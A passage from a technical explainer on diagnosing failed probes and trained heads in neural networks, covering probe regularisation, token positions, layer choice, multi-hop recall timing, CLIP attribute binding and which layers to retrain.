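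This criticism applies less to the layer-5 result for "same" and "different" than to the colour and shape results, which used distributed alignment search. That method trains its map to make the interventions succeed. Lepori and colleagues trained the "same" and "different" directions only to classify pairs, without using the model's answers. The intervention then added a fixed vector, whatever the objects looked like, so it could hardly have computed the comparison itself.

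## Judging a probe or trained head that fails

Suppose a same-different probe scores 52% on balanced pairs. The relation may be absent, uncomputed or unreadable, or the researcher may have trained the probe badly. The checks below run roughly from least to most work.

### Sample size and regularisation

A linear probe on d numbers can usually fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples. With 4,096 numbers per state and 2,000 training pairs, an unregularised probe can reach 100% on the training set whatever the layer contains, so only its test accuracy matters. If test accuracy rises as the training set grows, the probe was short of data. If the probe does badly even on a training set many times larger than d, more data won't help, because no weighted sum of the d numbers predicts the label well.

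The size of the test set matters too. With 200 balanced test pairs, a probe that guesses has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so accuracies of 52% and 55% are hard to tell apart. The standard error falls to half a point with 10,000 pairs. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026) used 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples for three of its four probing tasks, and somewhat fewer for the fourth.

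Regularisation usually penalises large weights, so a probe can miss a faint signal. In the attention head described earlier, whose start token had a value of 0.99, the outputs for "same" and "different" differed by only about 0.01. To move its score by 10 between those two cases, a probe needs a weight of about 1,000, which an ordinary penalty prevents. Rescaling each feature to the same variance over the dataset helps if the signal has its own entry. Otherwise, the researcher can weaken the penalty and choose its strength on a separate validation set.

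A planted signal shows how large a signal the probe could have missed. The researcher adds a small fixed vector to the state of every "same" pair and trains the probe again. If the probe can't find a planted vector of length 1, its earlier failure is no evidence against a real flag of that size.

### Other positions, and the cost of averaging

A well-trained probe can still fail because it reads the wrong position. Kawasaki and colleagues gave three models that take images and text yes-or-no questions about document images, such as whether a red box surrounds a title. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on each of four inputs: the average state of the image tokens, the average state of the question's tokens, the average state of all tokens, and the state of the last token. The last-token probe was the most accurate for many of the tasks and models.

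Accuracy with the image-token average stayed close to 50% on most of them. This is no evidence that the models can't recognise a title, because the image comes before the question and the causal mask stops the image tokens' states from depending on what the question asks. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for each kind of image, those states contain no information about the answer. Kawasaki and colleagues mention this explanation and add another, that averaging may dilute details that only a few tokens hold.

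The dilution grows with the number of positions averaged. Suppose one of n positions holds a flag of size 1, and every state varies in the flag's direction with standard deviation σ. At the position with the flag, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/σ. Averaging shrinks the flag to 1/n but shrinks independent noise only to σ/√n, so the ratio falls to 1/(σ√n). With 100 tokens, the ratio is ten times lower. If all the positions carry the flag, it keeps its full size in the average and the ratio improves by a factor of √n.

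Averaging can therefore help with properties that many tokens share. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used many of the same words but meant something else. A layer passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In ordinary and instruction-tuned language models, averaged states generally did better than the last token's state when the distractor changed an entity. The advantage was smaller on a harder test whose distractors also changed attributes and relations.

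For a relation between two particular tokens, probing each position separately is safer than probing the average over positions. If a probe succeeds at one position but fails on the average, the layer has the relation and the trained head should read that position. If probes fail at every position, the next step is to try another layer.

### Earlier and later layers

Probe accuracy can fall and rise again with depth, even for a property as basic as token identity. Rizwan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at each layer to identify the token at a position. Each probe mapped the hidden state to a vector and compared that vector with the model's input embeddings. In models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end.

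In a GPT-type model, the recovery shows that the middle layers still held the token's identity, though in a form that was harder to read linearly. Earlier positions never have access to the current token, so later layers can't retrieve its identity from them. Any information about the token in a late state, beyond what the preceding text predicts, must have passed through the middle-layer states at the same position.

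A pairwise probe that receives both tokens' states compares their identities itself, so its accuracy may dip in the middle layers and recover later even if the network never compares the tokens. Running a token-identity probe at the same layers helps to detect this. If the two probes' accuracies dip and recover together, the pairwise probe's late improvement is poor evidence that the network compares the tokens.

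The final layer is often a poor choice for a probe. In Kawasaki and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of probes on the last token often peaked before the final layer, perhaps because the last layers prepare the next word and the answer no longer has to stay linearly readable. Rizwan and colleagues likewise found that the best sentence embeddings for standard semantic tasks came from the last few layers, but not consistently from the very last one.

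#### Relations resolved too late

A relation may also appear in a layer too deep for the rest of the network to use it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that need two stored facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the performer, John Lennon (the bridge entity), and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They inserted hidden states into another prompt that led the model to describe the entity each state encoded. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, John Lennon typically became readable at "Imagine" around layer 9 and Yoko Ono at the last token around layer 16.

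Biran and colleagues proposed that some questions fail because the model resolves the bridge entity after the layers that contain the second fact. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the network again. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32–66% of the questions that a model had got wrong although it could recall both facts.

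Those rates are generous because a question counted as rescued if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. The timing data are mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong, which fits the proposal. In LLaMA 2 13B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong.

Later work supports part of this account and narrows it. *CaKE* (2025) examined failed two-hop questions in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and found that when the bridge entity could be detected at all, it typically emerged too late to be useful, around layer 21 in Llama 3. Back-patching helped mainly when a model could combine the same facts in some contexts but not others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found the sequential pattern. Evidence of the bridge entity was strong by layer 5, and the probability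 of the final answer rose after that.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that the order does not hold for longer chains. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that models recall many likely entities early and select among them later, and that back-patching works by restoring some of this early recall. They saw no inversion with two hops, so the result doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues' data. However, it makes an early, readable answer weak evidence that the model has worked through the steps.

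In the most direct test of timing, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), a model's own hidden state for a bridge entity was recorded from a neutral sentence and inserted into a two-hop question at different layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second hop succeeded much more often when the state was inserted between layers 2 and 10, but not when it was inserted in late layers. Across the models tested, accuracy rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the entity. A late layer can therefore contain the right entity in the model's own format without the model being able to use it for the second hop.

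A probe for the first answer would succeed at that late layer, but a probe for the final answer would fail at every layer. The remedy is to get the first answer into earlier layers or to give the model more layers. For networks that look up one hop per group of layers, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) proves that depth must grow with the number of hops. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that recalling facts about a pictured object is also a two-hop problem, since the model has to recognise the object before it can look anything up.

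### A probe that can compare tokens

If linear probes fail at every sensible position and layer, a pairwise probe or a small MLP can make the comparison itself. It needs at least as many examples as the linear probes, and a baseline run on the embeddings.

If a pairwise or MLP head does equally well on the embeddings, the network may not have compared the tokens, but the head can still solve the task.

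If a nonlinear probe fails on the embeddings but succeeds at layer 8, where a linear probe still fails, the network has done something useful by layer 8 and stored the result in a form that the linear probe can't read. Changing the labels, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, may then make a linear probe work too.

If it fails everywhere despite plenty of data, the states probably contain little usable information about the relation. Most likely, information about one of the tokens either never reached the probed states or is only weakly represented there.

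### Attention patterns

Attention patterns help to separate those reasons. If no attention head before the probed layer gives noticeable weight to the other token, directly or through a position in between, that token's trace is probably too weak to read. The trained head then also needs the other token's state as input.

If the attention weight between matching tokens is strong but the probe fails, this suggests that the match did not affect the hidden state, as in the constructed head with two equal values. A readout of the attention weights may then succeed.

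A heat map doesn't show what the network uses, so blocking the connection is a useful further test. Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from drawing on "Imagine" for seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Using this test and two ways of decoding hidden states, they detected information passing between the two positions in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. Shi used blocking to find out when the second hop stops using the bridge entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, cutting all attention to it from layer 24 of 28 onwards left at least 90% of the correct answers unchanged. If blocking the link between two tokens changes a model's same-different answers, the comparison or its ingredients passed through that link, and a failed probe has missed something.

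### Can the model do the task?

The last check is to put the question to the model. If it answers correctly, some component has computed the relation, and there is one place where a linear probe has to work. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final, normalised hidden state h by an output vector for that word. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is

(u_yes − u_no) · h

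plus a constant in some models. This is a linear probe. If choosing the higher of the two scores gives the right answer 95% of the time, a linear probe on the same states can reach at least 95%. A trained probe that gets 60% there has a fault in its data or training, and the researcher should fix that before drawing conclusions from other layers.

The test of the probe and the test of the model's answers have to use the same prompt. A model may compare two words only when a question requires it, so a probe on a plain sentence containing both words can fail even though the model answers the question correctly.

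A wrong answer is harder to interpret. On document structure, Qwen2.5-VL 32B answered 66.5% of Kawasaki and colleagues' questions correctly, while the best probe on its last token reached 92.9%. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The probe was trained on 100,000 labelled examples, while the model was given none. Kawasaki and colleagues also kept only questions that a smaller Qwen model got wrong, and reported the probe's accuracy at its best layer. Still, the model's wrong answers would have been poor evidence that its states lacked the information.

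If the model and all the probes fail, the simplest explanation is that the network doesn't compute the relation. But the probes could all miss a relation stored in an unusual form.

### Remedies for frozen features

Someone who trains a head on frozen features faces the same problem when the head fails, but their aim is to fix the head, and the right fix depends on where the failure lies.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | Unlikely to help |
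|---|---|---|
| Both tokens are present but not compared | A pairwise, MLP or attention-based head | More linear layers after an additive score |
| One token never reached the state | A head that also reads other positions | Any head on that state alone |
| The relation is readable elsewhere | A different layer or position | A larger head on the final layer |
| Two encoders store it in different directions | A linear map between them | A new encoder |
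| The encoder barely separates the cases | Retraining the encoder or adding other features | A projection of the old features |
| Later layers don't use a readable relation | Retraining the layers that should use it | Better input features |

A common attention-based head uses one learned query to take a weighted average of all the frozen states. If each state holds only its own token, each attention score depends on only one token. Rajaraman and colleagues' result implies that comparing even two bits then requires a second head, an MLP, or a query that comes from one of the two tokens.

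There is some evidence that a powerful attention-based readout can replace missing computation. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled self-attention in the image encoders of three vision-language models (language models that receive image features as input), which reduced how much information passed between image patches. The language models largely recovered the lost performance. The patches still held their own content, and the language models' attention layers could combine it.

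#### When a linear map is enough

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for captions, and it scores a pair by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often fails to score the correct caption above one that swaps the colours. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) confirmed this on three artificial datasets, where CLIP chose the right caption 50–58% of the time. Its embeddings seemed to list the colours and shapes without recording which colour belonged to which shape.

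They then trained linear probes on each encoder separately. One probe predicted the colour of the cube in a two-object scene, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. No combination of colour and object appeared in both the training and test data. On simple rendered shapes, average test accuracy was 96% for images and 100% for captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these scores with 12% for random guessing among eight colours. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a readout that knows which two colours are present can guess between them. They also trained control encoders to recognise all the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, so the encoders must have kept some links by accident. CLIP's scores are well above both the 50% baseline and the control scores. A list of colours and shapes would be identical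 for a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere, so CLIP's encoders must have computed which colour goes with which object.

Since each encoder had the relation, Koishigarina and colleagues left both frozen and trained one matrix A between them. The new score for an image embedding x and a caption embedding y is

x^T A y

They trained A on correct captions and on captions with the attributes swapped. These are the test results:

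| Dataset | Original CLIP | With matrix A | CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered shapes (CLEVR) | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Animals (PUG:SPAR) | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Animals, colours independent of position (PUG:SPARE) | 50% | 94% | 100% |

The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, and the retrained model 428 million.

A linear map helps here, even though extra linear layers can't improve an additive probe, because CLIP's score already multiplies the two embeddings. It is a pairwise score with W = I, and the map replaces I with a W that matches the directions in which the two encoders store the same relation. For rendered shapes, the cosine similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes rose from 0.20 before alignment to 0.75 after.

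On photographs, the gains were less even. For captions with scrambled word order, accuracy on one test rose from 48% to 81%, compared with 86% for a retrained CLIP. For attributes, it rose only from 63% to 69%, compared with 71% for retraining. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects. Probe accuracy on the image embeddings fell from about 90% for scenes with two objects to about 60% for scenes with many, which leaves less for any linear map to recover.

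#### When a projection is not enough

A projection can only use differences that the features contain. Koishigarina and colleagues cite Tong and colleagues (2024) for the finding that CLIP's image encoder often misses details needed to tell objects apart. If two images have almost the same embedding, a matrix can stretch the small difference between them, but it stretches any other variation in that direction just as much. In that case, the head needs features from an encoder that separates the images better.

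Search systems have a different limit. They usually compute one vector for each document in advance and one for each query when it arrives, then rank documents by the dot product of the two. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and length 1, so the documents lie on a circle. A query vector can rank any single document first by pointing in the same direction, but the top two documents are always neighbours on the circle. With ten documents, only 10 of the 45 possible pairs can be the top two, however well the query encoder is trained.

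More dimensions allow more combinations, but for any fixed dimension, the number of possible result sets grows only as a power of the number of documents, while the number of subsets grows exponentially. A linear map on the query vectors can't remove this limit, because its output is another query vector. A model that processes the query and a document together avoids the limit, because attention can compare their words. Such a model is slow, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

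Real embedding models handle relations poorly well before this limit. In Rizwan and colleagues' tests, models trained to embed text for meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor changed an entity, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues think this training rewards models for using the easiest difference between texts. However, their test uses a fixed distance, so some of these failures may be like CLIP's, where the embedding contains the relation but the distance gives it too little weight. A linear probe on the embeddings could test this with little effort.

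#### When the language model underuses good features

Good features can also sit in front of layers that make little use of them. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, connected several frozen image encoders to the same language model and compared its answers with a direct readout of the features. For the matching tasks, the readout took the features at a marked point and at four candidate points and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. These are the results for DINOv2, with a blank image as a control:

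| Task | Direct readout | Language model | Language model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture has the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Which object is the odd one out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

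On several tasks, the model did no better with the image than without it. The same direct readout still worked on the image tokens inside most of the language model's layers, so the features had not deteriorated on the way. Adding as many as ten trained vectors to the prompt made little difference. According to the project page for *Hidden in plain sight*, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projector that connects the two.

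The comparison somewhat favors the direct readout, which is given the locations of the marked points and only has to compare their features. The language model also has to find the dots and read their labels. *DepthLM*, which reached expert-level accuracy in judging distances by fine-tuning vision-language models on text answers, also identified pointing to the right pixel as a main bottleneck. It reached that accuracy without a special output head, which supports the view that the remedy is to change how the language model uses the features. Liu (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the answers of several model families without training, by masking the image to highlight regions that the deep layers already attended to.

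#### Which layers to retrain

When neither a new head nor a different layer is enough, the frozen weights have to change. Kawasaki and colleagues retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL 32B on each of their tasks, including a middle group of layers (13–43) and an upper group (44–63), always along with the output matrix.

| Task | Best probe before retraining | Answers before | Upper layers retrained | Middle layers retrained | All layers retrained |
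|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Words | 79.8% | 54.4% | 54.4% | 70.0% | 68.1% |
| Document structure | 92.9% | 66.5% | 67.7% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Comparisons in charts | 70.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 66.5% |

For document structure, retraining the middle layers hardly changed the probe's accuracy (93.2% afterwards) but raised the model's own accuracy by 16 points. The information was already readable before retraining, which mainly taught the model to use it.

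On charts, by contrast, the probe did poorly from the start. A question such as whether pale green is the lowest value requires comparing several elements. Even the best retraining schedule raised the accuracy of the network's answers only to 70.3% and the probe's to 74.5%. This looks much more like a case where the network had not computed the relation, and more training of the same kind may not be enough.

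Retraining the upper layers had surprisingly little effect, since 20 layers should be able to pass on an answer that a single linear map can read. The learning rate was low and the training sets allowed only about 500 updates, so these runs may have been too short to show what the upper layers could learn.

Shi's experiments show how to choose a more precise target for retraining. After fine-tuning on a sentence about a person's new citizenship, a model could name the new country 97–100% of the time. But Qwen2.5-7B answered only 30% of two-hop questions correctly when the first step relied on such a fact, compared with 54% when it relied on a fact the model knew before fine-tuning. In most questions, the layer-24 state of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]" was still closer to the old country than to the new one.

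Shi added a term to the training loss that corrects this state directly:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the retrained model's state at the end of the phrase, and e is the original model's state when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge entity. A similar term keeps the states for other people unchanged. With these additions, accuracy on the two-hop questions rose to 71%, although training included no two-hop examples. The test had only 213 questions and the result comes from a single preprint, but Shi found similar gains in two other models.
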